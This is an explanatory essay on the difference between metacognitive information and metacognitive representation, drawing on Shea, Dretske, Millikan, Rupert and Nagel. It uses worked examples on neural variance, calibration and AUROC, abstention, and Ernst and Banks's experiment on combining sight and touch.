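# Metacognitive information and metacognitive representation: when a signal of reliability is used for control

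## What is the difference between metacognitive information and metacognitive representation?

Metacognition is the monitoring and control of one's own mental processes. A student uses it when she goes back to a chapter because she doubts that she has learnt it. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, uses the example of a patient at the optician's who judges whether he sees more clearly through one lens than another, because this judgment concerns his eyesight and not the letters on the chart. Proust (2025), in *Metacognition*, starts the history of the research with Josef Hart, who showed in 1965 that people's feeling of knowing something they cannot currently recall is a reliable guide to their memory. The child psychologist John Flavell coined the word "metacognition" in the 1970s.

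Monitoring of this sort needs a reliability signal, a measurable state that correlates with how likely a perception, memory or answer is to be correct. This correlation can exist even if nothing in the brain uses it. Shea, Boldt and colleagues (2014), in *Supra-personal cognitive control and metacognition*, call the correlation alone metacognitive information. They reserve the term metacognitive representation for a state that represents a property of a cognitive process. On their account, a reliability signal does this once the system uses it to control its own thought or action.

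### The line-length example

Their example is the perception of a line. Suppose that the mean firing rate of a group of neurons in visual cortex represents how long the line is. The variance of the rates across the group then indicates how far the neurons "agree" about the length, and so how reliable the perception is. Here are two invented sets of rates for five neurons, in spikes per second:

| Occasion | Firing rates | Mean | Variance |
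|---|---|---|---|
| Rates close together | 38, 39, 40, 41, 42 | 40 | 2.5 |
| Rates far apart | 20, 30, 40, 50, 60 | 40 | 250 |

If five spikes per second stand for one centimetre, the mean gives a length of 8 cm on both occasions. Individual neurons give lengths between 7.6 and 8.4 cm on the first occasion and between 4 and 12 cm on the second. If the neurons' errors are independent, the standard error of the mean is about 0.14 cm on the first occasion and 1.4 cm on the second.

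If a process that guides the hand to pick up a rod of that length takes in only the mean, the fingers open to 8 cm on both occasions and the variance has no effect on what the person does. A researcher with an electrode in each neuron could still tell from the variance which estimate was more likely to be badly off, so the variance carries metacognitive information, but it is not a metacognitive representation. If the process also takes in the variance and relies less on vision and more on touch when the variance is large, then on Shea and colleagues' proposal the variance counts as a metacognitive representation, and its use for control is metacognition. The five neurons fire exactly as before, and the difference is in the consumer, the process inside the system that takes the signal as input and acts on it.

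The example simplifies the physiology. Shea and colleagues cite Drugowitsch and Pouget (2012), *Probabilistic vs. non-probabilistic approaches to the neurobiology of perceptual decision-making*, for the point about variance, but the neural code that Drugowitsch and Pouget favour carries reliability differently. In that code, different neurons respond best to different values of the stimulus, so their activity forms a hill over the range of possible values. The position of the hill indicates the most likely value, and a higher hill goes with more reliable evidence. Neurons in such a population fire at very different rates even when the evidence is excellent, so a large variance across them need not indicate disagreement. The distinction between metacognitive information and metacognitive representation still holds, because a later process can fail to use the height of a hill just as it can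 fail to use a variance.

### The 2014 definitions

In their glossary, Shea and colleagues define metacognitive information as information about a property of a cognitive process, and add that information is "just a matter of correlation, strong or weak". This definition is very easy to meet. If a person's slow answers are wrong slightly more often than her quick ones, her response time carries metacognitive information, whether or not she or any part of her brain registers it.

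A metacognitive representation represents a property of a cognitive process, such as the reliability of a perception, which is the glossary's example. An object-level representation represents anything else, such as what a stimulus is, where it is or what it is worth. In the example above, the mean firing rate is an object-level representation because it represents length, which is a property of the line. The same five neurons carry object-level information in their mean and metacognitive information in their variance. Metacognition is the use of metacognitive representations.

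The paper is not quite consistent about when metacognitive information becomes a metacognitive representation. According to the glossary, this happens when the system represents the information and uses it for cognitive control, which sounds like two requirements. In the body of the paper, use is enough, so the variance counts as a metacognitive representation if it controls how much the perception influences the rest of cognition. The second version is easier to test, because an experimenter can look for use without first settling what else a representation might need. Whether use is enough depends on one's theory of representation, and philosophers disagree about that. Neither version makes use a necessary condition. A system might represent its own unreliability and, on some occasion, do nothing about it, so failing to find use is weaker evidence against a metacognitive representation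 than finding use is for one.

The paper also has a smaller inconsistency in how it describes metacognition. The glossary gives its purpose as "often, but not exclusively" cognitive control, while the body of the paper treats all metacognition as a form of cognitive control. Under the glossary's definition, someone who merely remarks that she is unsure could count as engaging in metacognition.

Other authors define metacognition more narrowly. For Fleming, it is the set of mechanisms that let people form beliefs about their own mental operations, and a person can rely more on touch when vision is noisy without forming any such belief. *Knowing Ourselves Together*, a later paper on the cultural origins of metacognition, uses the word without a qualifier only for the conscious, reportable kind. The 2014 definitions cover both automatic and reportable processes. Because they depend on what a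 signal does, whether or not its owner is aware of it, they are useful for comparing very different systems.

### Why only some cognitive control is metacognitive

Metacognition is usually defined as "cognition about cognition". Shea and colleagues object that researchers often read this so broadly that it covers any cognitive process that receives information from another and influences it. All cognitive control does that, since cognitive control is the use of a system's goals to guide its own thought and behaviour. On this reading, "metacognition" would not identify a distinct kind of process, and any animal with cognitive control would automatically count as having it.

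Proust describes a related worry. One tradition explains metacognition by feedback loops of the kind that George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram described in 1960, in which a system compares its present state with the desired one, acts to reduce the difference, and repeats this until no difference remains. Keeping one's balance works the same way, so critics of the broad view ask why it should not also count as metacognition, a consequence they consider absurd. Defenders reply that metacognition assesses the informational quality of activities such as remembering and categorising, and that it works through conscious feelings. The 2014 definition suggests a reply that does not rely on consciousness. A process that corrects the body's tilt responds to a representation of tilt, which is not a property of a cognitive process, so on that definition the process is not metacognitive even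 though it uses feedback loops.

On this definition, whether control is metacognitive depends on the content of the representation that guides it. Shea and colleagues name value and abstract goals as object-level guides. For example, a student might spend an hour on one chapter and ten minutes on another because the first carries more marks in the exam. She is regulating her own learning, so "cognition about cognition" covers the case, but she is relying on a fact about the exam. If she instead spends the hour on that chapter because her memory of it seems weak, she is relying on a representation of her own memory, and her control is metacognitive. An observer would see the same hour of reading in both cases.

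The paper's own example of metacognitive control is conflict between actions. Such conflict arises in the Stroop test, which Proust uses to illustrate cognitive control. A person sees the word RED in blue ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Because reading is so practised, the response "red" becomes active alongside "blue". Keeping the goal of naming the ink in mind can help by favouring the processing of colour over the processing of words. This goal represents the task, so control that draws on it alone is not metacognitive. The system may also represent that two incompatible responses are active, and this may trigger further control over the choice between them. That control is metacognitive because the representation concerns the state of the person's own response selection, though either kind of control can lead to the correct answer.

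Fleming draws the boundary in much the same place. He assigns the signals that maintain the current task to the first-order system that performs it. Metacognition is involved when a mechanism monitors how well the task is going and increases reliance on cognitive control as a result. On his account, research on error correction, which other authors have often classed under cognitive control, is therefore also part of the study of metacognition.

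### Confidence, calibration, AUROC and abstention

Confidence is a system's own estimate of the probability that its decision is correct. The line example shows how a system could compute confidence from a variance. If the question is whether the line is longer than 7 cm, the answer is yes on both occasions, because both sets of firing rates give 8 cm. Assuming that the errors follow a bell curve with the standard errors given above, and that all lengths were equally likely beforehand, the probability that "yes" is correct is about 76% for the scattered rates and over 99.9% for the close ones. If the question is whether the line is longer than 4 cm, the probability is 99.8% even for the scattered rates. Confidence therefore depends on the question as well as the variance. Fleming uses "uncertainty" for a quantity, such as the length of a line, and "confidence" for one's own decision or action.

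Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the observed frequency of being right. *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging* gives the example of a participant who believes she got 75% of a set of face-name pairs right and did. She is well calibrated. If she had believed she got 90% right, she would have been overconfident by 15 percentage points.

A person can be well calibrated without having any idea which of her answers are wrong. If the same participant puts 75% on every pair, she is still perfectly calibrated. Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, call the ability to tell one's correct answers from one's errors metacognitive sensitivity, and they say researchers often confuse it with the general level of confidence. One measure of sensitivity is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It equals the probability that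 a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher signal value than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If three correct answers have confidence ratings of 90, 80 and 40, and two wrong answers have ratings of 60 and 30, there are six pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The correct answer has the higher rating in five of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Lowering every rating by 20 points would change the person's calibration but not her AUROC. *Measuring metacognitive performance* counts this as the measure's main advantage over a simple correlation between confidence and accuracy.

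The AUROC also has a weakness, which is that it tends to rise when the task gets easier. Fleming and Lau illustrate this with an extreme case. Someone who performs at chance is right only by luck, so she cannot pick out her correct answers by introspection, however good her introspection is. A difference in AUROC between two people, or two species, may therefore reflect only a difference in how well they do the task. Fleming and Lau prefer meta-*d*′, which measures metacognitive sensitivity in the same units as task performance (*d*′). If the ratio of meta-*d*′ to *d*′ is 0.7, then 30% of the evidence available for the decision is lost when the person judges her confidence. Fleming's later review reports that other researchers have challenged the claim that this ratio is fully independent of performance.

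Researchers can compute an AUROC for any signal, including one that only they can see. Say that a person makes 100 judgments about lines while a researcher records the variance of the firing rates:

| Variance | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 45 | 5 |
| Large | 30 | 20 |

If small variance counts as the higher signal value and ties count as half, the AUROC is 0.70, which establishes that the variance carries metacognitive information. But the table could look the same even if no process in the person's brain took the variance as input.

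Abstention, or opting out, means declining to answer, often in exchange for a smaller but certain reward. Suppose a correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong answer nothing and a pass 7. Answering earns 9 points on average when the variance is small and 6 when it is large. A person who passes on exactly the 50 judgments with large variance scores 800 points. If she answers everything she scores 750, and if she passes on 50 judgments at random she scores about 725. The correlation between variance and accuracy is the same in all three cases, but she gains from it only when she passes on the judgments with large variance.

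A person, an animal or a language model can have a signal that predicts its success without reading that signal and acting on it. A high AUROC doesn't show whether the system does so. Well-timed abstention is better evidence because the system itself does it, but a person with 800 points might have passed on the lines that looked faint without any process in her brain using the variance.

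## What must be added to a correlation to make it a representation?

A representation's content is what it is about. A theory of content is an attempt to explain why a physical state, such as a pattern of firing, represents anything at all, and why it represents one thing instead of another, without relying on something that already has content. Shea and colleagues propose that the variance becomes a metacognitive representation when the system uses it. Their proposal fits a family of theories on which correlation matters but is not enough for representation.

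### The argument for a use condition

Correlations are too common for correlation alone to make a state a representation. In a reply to reviewers of his 2018 book, also titled *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea uses a very weak definition of information. A state carries information about a condition if the probability of the condition given the state differs from its overall probability. In the earlier table of 100 judgments about lines, 75% of all answers are correct, but 90% of those with small variance are, so small variance carries the information that the answer is correct. It probably also carries the information that the light is good and that the person is wide awake. The brightness of the lamp correlates with the person's accuracy too, because she sees better when it is bright. If correlation were enough, the lamp would represent the reliability of her eyesight.

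A representation can also be wrong, and a correlation alone doesn't account for this. Suppose a visual illusion shifts all five neurons in the same direction. They agree closely, so the variance is small, but the perception is badly off. Occasions like this weaken the correlation, but they don't count as mistakes on that basis, because a correlation is a fact about many occasions taken together, exceptions included. Some further fact has to make it the case that small variance ought to go with a reliable perception. In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed a strict definition of information, on which a state carries information about a condition only if it makes the condition certain. Sebastián and Artiga point out in *Information and Metacognition*, a paper for the 2015 Minds Online conference, that hardly anything in nature meets this standard, and that a state that does can never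 misrepresent.

Errors in a representation help explain failures in behaviour. Suppose a person reaches for a 10 cm rod while an illusion makes her neurons agree on 8 cm. Her other hand is already touching the rod, but the process that combines sight and touch gives vision nearly all the weight because the variance among those neurons is small. Her fingers open to 8 cm and she knocks the rod over. Vision favoured the wrong opening because it had the length wrong, and touch did not correct it because the small variance wrongly indicated that vision was reliable. In a similar case that Shea describes, a state represents the speeds of moving objects as averaging 100 degrees per second with a standard deviation of 10, and the actions it guides usually succeed. If the real speeds change to an average of 95 with a standard deviation of 15, some of the actions will go wrong, and the distance between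 the represented and real distributions should explain how often or by how much.

Now suppose the process uses only the mean. The variance is just as misleading as before, but the grasp would fail in the same way even if the variance were large. So whether the variance correctly indicates reliability does not help explain what the person does. A correlation with reliability is therefore not enough to make a state in her brain a representation of reliability.

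This argument rules out signals that have no consumer, but it does not show that having a consumer is enough. It also depends on how closely one ties representation to the explanation of behaviour. In a second reply to critics, Shea (2021, *Representation in Cognitive Science*) ties them rather loosely. He thinks some simple systems contain representations even though we could explain their behaviour without mentioning content, because they have the same kind of organisation as more complex systems in which content is indispensable.

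Frances Egan, who reviewed Shea's book, doubts that explanations ever need to appeal to content. She argues that correlations between internal states and the world are enough. On this view, we can explain the rod case by saying that large variance goes with poor vision and that a process relies more on touch when the variance is large. Adding that the variance "represents" poor vision would explain nothing more. Shea answers that correlations can explain how a system reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. His answer requires a fact about which outcomes are successes, and Robert Rupert attacks this part of his theory.

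### Why a closer correlation does not solve the problem

One might hope to avoid talk of use by being more selective about correlations. Perhaps a state represents whatever it correlates with best. Many neuroscientists seem to reason this way when they take a neuron in early vision to represent the stimulus most likely to make it respond strongly. Sebastián and Artiga test a version of the idea based on a 2001 theory by Marius Usher. On this version, a state R represents a condition S if and only if:

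- R is more probable given S than given any other condition; and
- S is more probable given R than given any other representation that the organism has.

These conditions only compare probabilities, so R can sometimes occur without S, and misrepresentation is possible again.

Sebastián and Artiga's main example is a person who sees a red object moving. Different parts of her visual system register colour and motion, and a later area combines the two. They argue that the combined state correlates better with the earlier brain states than with the object, because the object affects the combined state only through those earlier states. In the original paper, they chose the early representation of motion as the better correlate. Dan Ryder pointed out in a comment published with the paper that many moving things are not red, so the motion state often occurs without the combined state. He suggested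 using the early states for red and for motion together, and Sebastián and Artiga accepted the correction.

In a hypothetical version of the repaired example, 90 out of 100 red moving objects produce both early states. The combined state follows in 88 of those 90 cases and never occurs otherwise. Its probability is then 0.88 given a red moving object, but about 0.98 (88/90) given the pair of early states. Whenever the combined state occurs, the pair has occurred too, so no other representation indicates the pair better. The theory then implies that her perception of a red moving object represents activity in her own visual cortex.

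Sebastián and Artiga also describe a case in the opposite direction, where the theory turns a representation of one's own mind into a representation of the world. They suppose that a state represents that one is seeing red, but that it can also have another cause. If this other cause nearly always accompanies red things in a particular place, the state may occur there even when the person's vision has missed the red thing. The state could then correlate better with red things than with seeing red. On the theory, it would represent red things, and the person could lose the ability to think that she is seeing red just by moving somewhere with different correlations.

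Rosa Cao, the other commentator, replies that this begs the question. She sees no independent reason to say that a state represents seeing red if it tracks red things better than it tracks seeing red. I think that is a fair criticism of the second example, in which Sebastián and Artiga stipulate the content.

The example of the moving object is harder to dismiss, because hardly anyone would accept that seeing a red ball is representing one's own visual cortex. Cao instead objects that people recognise an object from many angles and in many lights, so many different early states lead to the same later state. The later state may then track the object better than it tracks any one early state. Sebastián and Artiga answer that it will track the occurrence of one or another of those early states better still.

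Some defenders of informational theories have tried to block this result by restricting what a state can represent. Chris Eliasmith holds that a state cannot represent anything inside the system that is computationally related to it. This gives the right answer for the moving object, but it also makes representations of one's own brain states impossible by definition, and so rules out metacognition. Brian Skyrms is more permissive and treats content as a list of how much a state raises or lowers the probability of every condition. Cao accepts that a state can have both internal and external content on such a list, but Sebastián and Artiga reply that cognitive science needs to distinguish the two.

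If a signal represented whatever it correlated with best, most high-level perceptions would count as metacognitive representations, and any animal with several stages of visual processing would have metacognition. What the variance represented would also depend on the surroundings, even if the brain always used it in the same way. It might represent flicker in a room where a flickering lamp was the main cause of the variance among the neurons, and the reliability of the perception in another room. Researchers therefore cannot establish that a signal is a metacognitive representation just by finding that it correlates more closely with accuracy than with any feature of the stimulus.

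The 2015 argument is about which content a state has, given that it is a representation. In *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, Artiga and Sebastián argue that informational theories also fail to explain what makes a state a representation.

### Dretske, Millikan and Shea on what is missing

A common remedy is to appeal to biological function, an approach called teleosemantics. According to a review of Karen Neander's work in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, teleosemantics roughly identifies content with the conditions under which a state is correct, and tries to specify those conditions in terms that biology and neuroscience already use. Sebastián and Artiga warn that appealing to function does not settle much by itself, because one can still ask whether the combined visual state has the function of carrying information about the red object or about the early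 states. The answer depends on how a state gets its function, which Dretske, Ruth Millikan and Shea each explain differently.

In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske proposed that an indicator becomes a representation when learning makes it a cause of behaviour because of what it indicates. The variance might at first have no influence on how a person grasps a rod. When the variance is large, grasps that rely on vision tend to miss and grasps that rely on touch tend to succeed. These successes strengthen a connection between large variance and reliance on touch. The variance now affects the hand because it indicated poor vision, and it has acquired the function of indicating poor vision. When an illusion makes the neurons agree on the wrong length, the variance fails to perform this function, which on Dretske's theory is misrepresentation. If a chance mutation had just created the same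 connection, the variance would affect the hand in the same way but would not yet represent anything.

On Millikan's theory, the content of a signal is the condition that must hold for the signal's consumer to perform its function in the way that explains its past success. In one of her examples, a beaver slaps the water with its tail and other beavers take cover. The slap represents danger because taking cover benefits them only when there is danger, and it would still represent danger even if most slaps were false alarms. In the grasping example, the consumer is the process that divides the weight between sight and touch. Relying on touch when the variance is large helps the fingers open to the right width only if vision is poor, so large variance represents poor vision. On this theory, large variance can represent poor vision without having been a good indicator of it. The two might have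 coincided on only a minority of occasions, provided that those occasions explain why the process survived.

Shea's theory adds a history of success to the correlation. A system has what he calls a task function when it produces an outcome in varied circumstances and when natural selection, learning or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival has stabilised that outcome. The content of a state is the correlated condition that directly explains how the system came to perform its task. Shea illustrates this with a rat that has learnt a route to food. A cell in its hippocampus fires when the rat is at a certain location. The firing also correlates with being at a place with a little black dot on the floor, and with seeing landmarks at particular angles. Setting off in the learnt direction led to food because the rat was at that location, and this reinforced the route. The dot is relevant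 only because it marks the location, so the cell represents the location and not the dot.

The variance affects the hand only in combination with the estimates from sight and touch. Grasps succeeded when the opening of the fingers matched the length of the rod, and the variance helped to produce that match because large variance correlated with poor vision. Large variance may also have correlated with dim light, but relying on touch in dim light helps only because dim light makes vision poor. On Shea's theory, the variance therefore represents the reliability of vision.

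Cao describes a test of this kind from Shea's *Reward Prediction Error Signals are Meta-Representational* (2012), which compares what would happen if different correlations contributed to the task. Relying on touch when variance is large would still help the person if large variance went with poor vision but no longer with dim light. It would stop helping if large variance went with dim light but no longer with poor vision. The test therefore separates the reliability of vision from the lighting, but it is less clear that it separates a fact about the visual process from a fact about how long the rod might be.

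### Rupert's objection and Shea's reply

Shea's theory is partly a claim about scientific practice. *Teleosemantics, Structural Resemblance and Predictive Processing* describes his method as asking which kind of content provides the explanations in successful experiments. Rupert (2021), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, a review of Shea's book, argues that Shea has misread the practice. Rupert thinks that cognitive science explains deviations from a null hypothesis, rather than success or failure as such. For example, the null hypothesis predicts that the text a person has read will be unrelated to what she later writes when asked about it. The two are in fact related, and cognitive scientists try to model the mechanism responsible. A teacher may call the result a success, but Rupert thinks this label is no more relevant to the science than calling a hurricane bad is to meteorology.

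Rupert adds cases in which it hardly makes sense to speak of success. A person throws a broken can-opener across the room in frustration. Another sees the word "stamp" too briefly to notice it and becomes more likely to write "lamp" when listing furniture. Psychiatrists want to know why one patient believes that he is a great man and another believes that he is dead. Rupert expects explanations of such behaviour to involve representations, but doubts that a history of successful performance could determine their content. He suggests treating the history of a correlation as one statistical variable among others and asking how much it helps to predict what the person does now.

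Shea replies that Rupert is answering a broader question about which behaviour cognitive science studies, whereas Shea is asking which outcomes correct representation can explain. He thinks delusions support his view, because patients' radical misrepresentation of the world partly explains the trouble in their lives. He attributes priming effects like the "lamp" example to physical properties of the representations rather than their content. He uses "success" in a non-evaluative sense, since a correct representation can help someone to catch a falling child or to stab a victim. He points out that covariation is common throughout the sciences, so a statistical theory still has to explain what is special about representation.

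This answers the hurricane comparison better than it answers the can-opener example. Throwing things in frustration may have a stabilised function, but Shea does not identify one. The objection matters less for reliability signals, because a perceptual judgment is correct or incorrect whatever anyone thinks of the outcome. Failures of metacognition also fit Shea's account. If someone checks a door five times because she distrusts an accurate memory of locking it, a misrepresentation of her memory's reliability explains the wasted time. Rupert could study the same case by asking how well past correlations between the signal and her memory errors predict her checking. He allows that stabilisation might fix content roughly as Shea proposes, without the emphasis on success, so the two could agree about what the signal represents.

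### Three test cases

A signal seems able to remain a representation while no process is using it. Consider a person who has learnt, over many evenings in a dim workshop, how far to trust her eyes there. Her brain stores an estimate of their reliability, which no process uses while she is asleep. If a signal were a representation only while in use, the estimate would stop being one when she fell asleep and become one again when she picked up a tool, which would be odd. The theories of Dretske, Millikan and Shea avoid this result because they make representation depend on the role that a state has acquired.

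An estimate that no process has yet used is a harder case. Suppose that she tries on new glasses and stores a first estimate of how well she sees through them, but takes them off before doing anything else, so the estimate has not contributed to any success. Shea allows a state to have content because it belongs to a range of states to which later processes respond systematically. The new estimate can therefore have content if her brain stores such estimates in a common form and a process already reads the others. An estimate that no process could ever retrieve would not have content in this way.

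Noise can change behaviour even if no process uses it. In the line example, if the hand follows the mean alone, the opening of the fingers will be about ten times as scattered when the firing rates are far apart as when they are close together. An experimenter who made the neurons noisier would therefore change the person's behaviour, although no process in her brain uses the variance. Shea allows for this when he says that a state can have sensitivities whose later effects are irrelevant to its role in computation. The scatter is a by-product, and removing it would improve her grasps. But if a process used the variance, relying more on touch when it was large, then depriving that process of the variance would make her grasps worse.

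The distinction is less sharp if the scatter itself is useful. A beginner who varies her grip more when her vision is poor may discover a better grip, and learning could preserve the scatter for this reason. On Dretske's and Millikan's theories, the scatter might then have content. Shea would also ask whether it plays a part in a computation or merely makes the hand less steady.

A process can also use a signal for a purpose unrelated to reliability. Suppose the variance grows with the number of hours a person has been awake, and a process controlling sleep takes it as an input. The process evolved this way because large variance went with a need for sleep. The variance still correlates with errors in her perception, and a process uses it to guide what she does, so it passes the simple rule. But its correlation with errors does not explain why the process uses it. On all three theories, the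 variance represents the need for sleep for that process. If another process used the same variance to decide how far to rely on touch, the variance could represent poor vision for that process. Shea notes that early signals often serve several purposes, and thinks this tends to make their content less specific.

### Is the 2014 definition circular?

The sleep case is a problem because a process can use a state without using the metacognitive information it carries. Shea and colleagues partly guard against this in the body of their paper, where they describe the use as control over a perception's influence. The glossary's phrase, "represented and used for cognitive control", is circular if it is meant to explain what turns information into a representation, because it already contains the word "represented".

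On a more charitable reading, the glossary assumes the general idea of representation and defines only the metacognitive kind, so the definition is not circular. But the requirement of use is then redundant, because information about reliability that the system represents is already a metacognitive representation. According to the glossary, information also "need not be used or represented", which suggests that use and representation are separate. The main text's claim that use is enough is more informative, but it needs support from a theory of representation that the paper does not set out.

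The theories discussed above suggest a version that avoids the word. A state represents the reliability of a cognitive process if:

- the state correlates with that reliability;
- another process in the system takes the state as an input when it guides thought or action; and
- that process responds to the state as it does because of the correlation, for example because learning or natural selection favoured the response.

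These conditions are closest to Dretske's and Shea's accounts, since Millikan would not require a general correlation. The stored estimate in the workshop meets them, but the noise and the signal for sleep do not. Like the 2014 definitions, these conditions allow something to be a representation without being used.

Some philosophers would deny that the three conditions are even sufficient. *Predictive processing and the representation wars* argues that teleosemantics can assign content only to states that we already have reason to call representations, so it cannot show that a mechanism contains any. The review of Neander's work gives teleosemantics a more ambitious aim, to find sufficient conditions for being a representation as well as a way to identify content. If the first paper is right, the three conditions pick out information that a system uses for its reliability, and calling it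 a representation needs a further argument.

The neuroscientist John Krakauer holds that a system has representations only if it works with a model that it can use independently of its current input, for instance to plan a route before setting out. A variance that shifts weight from sight to touch during a grasp would not meet this requirement. Shea replies that Krakauer confuses the evidence for representations with what makes something a representation. Physicists need general relativity to explain Mercury's orbit but not a cannonball's path, yet the structures the theory describes exist on earth too. Similarly, he argues, representations may be easiest to recognise in a system that plans ahead but also be present in one that only reacts. He does not think that every successful system has them, since a simple collection of reflexes can also produce a robust outcome. For example, a person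 whose fingers always opened to 12 cm would pick up an 8 cm or 10 cm rod without any estimate of how well she could see it.

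## Does giving an unreliable signal less weight amount to representing its reliability?

People who look at an object while holding it get an estimate of its size from each sense, and they combine the two. Shea and colleagues cite an experiment on this by Ernst and Banks (2002) as an example of a signal that controls how much a perception influences the rest of cognition. If the example is apt, anyone who looks at a cup while picking it up is probably engaging in metacognition. Other philosophers find that absurd, and the experiment does not establish how the brain produces the result.

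### How people combine sight and touch

Suppose that a person judges the height of a ridge by looking at it and gripping it between finger and thumb. Over many trials, the estimates from each sense scatter around the true height with some variance. If the errors of the two senses are independent and follow bell curves, and all heights were equally likely beforehand, one rule gives the combined estimate with the lowest variance. It weights each estimate by the inverse of its variance, divided by the sum of the inverse variances:

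weight of sight = (1/variance of sight) ÷ (1/variance of sight + 1/variance of touch)

Suppose sight indicates 50 mm with a standard deviation of 1 mm, and touch indicates 55 mm with a standard deviation of 2 mm. The variances are 1 and 4, so the inverse variances are 1 and 0.25. Sight gets a weight of 1/1.25, or 0.8, and touch gets 0.2. The combined estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 55 = 51 mm, with a standard deviation of about 0.89 mm, lower than for either sense alone. If the standard deviation of sight rises to 3 mm, the weights become about 0.31 and 0.69, and the estimate moves to about 53.5 mm even though the two measurements are unchanged.

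Ernst and Banks tested whether people follow this rule. Their four observers saw a simulated ridge, about 55 mm high, in a three-dimensional display of random dots, and felt it through two devices that pushed back against the finger and thumb. The experimenters made sight less reliable by shifting the dots randomly in depth, at four levels of noise. They first measured each sense alone by asking which of two ridges was taller. The smallest difference that observers could reliably detect by touch was about 8.5% of the ridge's height. By sight it was about 4% without noise and 20% at the highest noise level. The formula therefore gives sight a weight of about 0.82 without noise and about 0.15 with the most noise.

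The observers then used both senses at once. They compared an ordinary ridge, whose seen and felt heights matched, with one whose seen and felt heights the experimenters had made differ by up to 6 mm. The observers weren't told about this conflict, and none of them noticed it. If a ridge that looks 52 mm high and feels 58 mm high seems equal to an ordinary ridge of 53.2 mm, the observer has given sight a weight of 0.8, because 53.2 is four-fifths of the way from 58 to 52. The measured weights were close to the predicted ones. Observers also detected smaller differences in height with both senses than with either alone, about as the formula predicts.

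The noise level changed at random from trial to trial, and each ridge was present for one second, so the observers' brains must have set the weights within that second. This makes it hard to explain the result by a general habit of relying on one sense, but we can't infer from this what set the weights.

### Three mechanisms that produce the same weights

The formula describes what an ideal observer would do. *Bayesian Perception*, the abstract of a critical talk on such models, describes the temptation to presume, when people come close to the ideal, that their perceptual systems carry out the model's calculations and represent probabilities. At least three quite different mechanisms could have produced weights like those in the experiment.

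The most literal one has a separate variance variable. Some process estimates how noisy vision currently is, perhaps from the disagreement among visual neurons, and a separate group of neurons carries this estimate. The process that combines the senses receives the estimate along with the two heights and computes the weights from it, so it clearly acts on a reliability signal. If learning or natural selection favoured this arrangement because the variable correlates with the reliability of vision, the variable meets the conditions set out earlier for a metacognitive representation.

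A probabilistic population code gets the same weights without a separate variable. Wei Ji Ma, Jeffrey Beck, Peter Latham and Alexandre Pouget proposed it in 2006. As in the code that Drugowitsch and Pouget favour, activity forms a hill over the possible heights, and noisier evidence produces a lower hill. In a simple version, each neuron's average response falls off around its preferred height as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 mm, and its spike counts vary in the random way that statisticians call Poisson. The best estimate of the height is then the average preferred height, with each neuron counted once for every spike it fires. The variance of this estimate is 10² divided by the total number of spikes. To combine sight and touch, the brain only has to add the spikes of visual and tactile neurons that prefer the same height:

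| Condition | Spikes from sight (50 mm) | Spikes from touch (55 mm) | Sum | Combined estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear sight | 100 | 25 | 125 | 51 mm | 0.89 mm |
| Noisy sight | 11 | 25 | 36 | 53.5 mm | 1.67 mm |

These are the results the formula gave, but no neuron computes a variance or a weight. Adding works because the errors are independent, so the probability of both sets of spikes, given some height, is the product of their separate probabilities. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, and in this code each logarithm is a sum over spikes.

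It is harder to decide whether any part of this mechanism takes reliability as an input. The adding stage takes in spikes, and the same spikes carry both the estimate of height and its reliability. That alone does not rule out a metacognitive representation, since the variance in Shea and colleagues' example is also a property of the same neurons whose mean represents length. The heights of the hills also help make the combined estimate more precise, unlike noise that merely makes a hand unsteady. If something equalised the two spike totals without moving the hills, the combined estimate would always fall midway between the two senses' estimates, and with clear sight its standard deviation would rise from 0.89 to 1.12 mm.

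It is doubtful whether the scheme meets the condition that the consumer responds as it does because of the correlation with reliability. Neurons add up their inputs in many kinds of circuits, so the weighting might be a lucky consequence of how neurons work. But the scheme also needs connections that match visual and tactile neurons with the same preferred height. If learning built these connections because the combined estimates were good, and the estimates were good partly because taller hills came from better evidence, then the scheme meets the condition.

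The simplest mechanism is a fixed rule triggered by context. The brain might give sight a weight of 0.8 in bright light and 0.31 in the dark, without estimating how well it is seeing. The signal that sets the weights carries information about the light, and it also correlates with the reliability of vision as long as light is what makes vision better or worse. If the person's glasses steam up in a bright room, the standard deviation of sight rises to 3 mm, but the rule still gives sight a weight of 0.8. The combined estimate then has a standard deviation of about 2.4 mm, which is larger than it would be with her eyes shut.

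On Shea's theory of content, a signal that only set these weights might represent poor vision, although it would be natural to say that the rule uses only an object-level representation of the light. As in the rod example, darkness mattered only because it made vision poor. But Shea gives early states in a computation the contents that explain how later states come to correlate with the condition that matters. An early signal could therefore represent darkness, and a later one that takes it as input could represent the reliability of sight. A signal that also widened the pupils and sent the person to look for a lamp would be an even better candidate for representing darkness.

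### Nagel's case against calling it metacognition

In *The Meanings of Metacognition*, a commentary on Proust's book *The Philosophy of Metacognition*, Nagel (2014) uses multisensory integration as a plain example of something that nobody would count as metacognitive, although Shea and colleagues had counted it as metacognitive a few months earlier. She accepts that the weight given to each sense tracks its current precision almost perfectly, and that one might expect a dedicated monitor to read off the error and adjust the weights. But she thinks no monitor is necessary, because the weighting follows from how populations of neurons encode probabilities, and she cites the 2006 model.

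Nagel's description of the model is slightly off. She says a noisy stimulus makes a wider spread of neurons fire, whereas in the population code above it makes the hill lower. The wider spread belongs to a sketch at the end of Ernst and Banks's paper, in which the brain multiplies the visual and tactile hills point by point and the narrower hill has more influence on where the product peaks. They offered this sketch to show that the brain might never calculate variances explicitly, though they allowed that it might calculate them. Nagel's argument works equally well with either version. Ernst and Banks, whose experiment Shea and colleagues cite as a case of reliability being used, themselves suggested how the brain could combine the two signals without computing their reliability.

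Nagel concludes that information about the perceiver enters only as a by-product of responding to external objects. In genuine metacognition, by contrast, she holds that information about one subsystem serves as input to another and has effects of its own. Her example is fluency, the feeling that something is easy to process. In an experiment by Norbert Schwarz and colleagues, people recalled either six or twelve occasions on which they had been assertive. Those who recalled twelve then rated themselves as less assertive, apparently because recalling so many had felt hard. The effect disappeared when they believed background music was making recall difficult.

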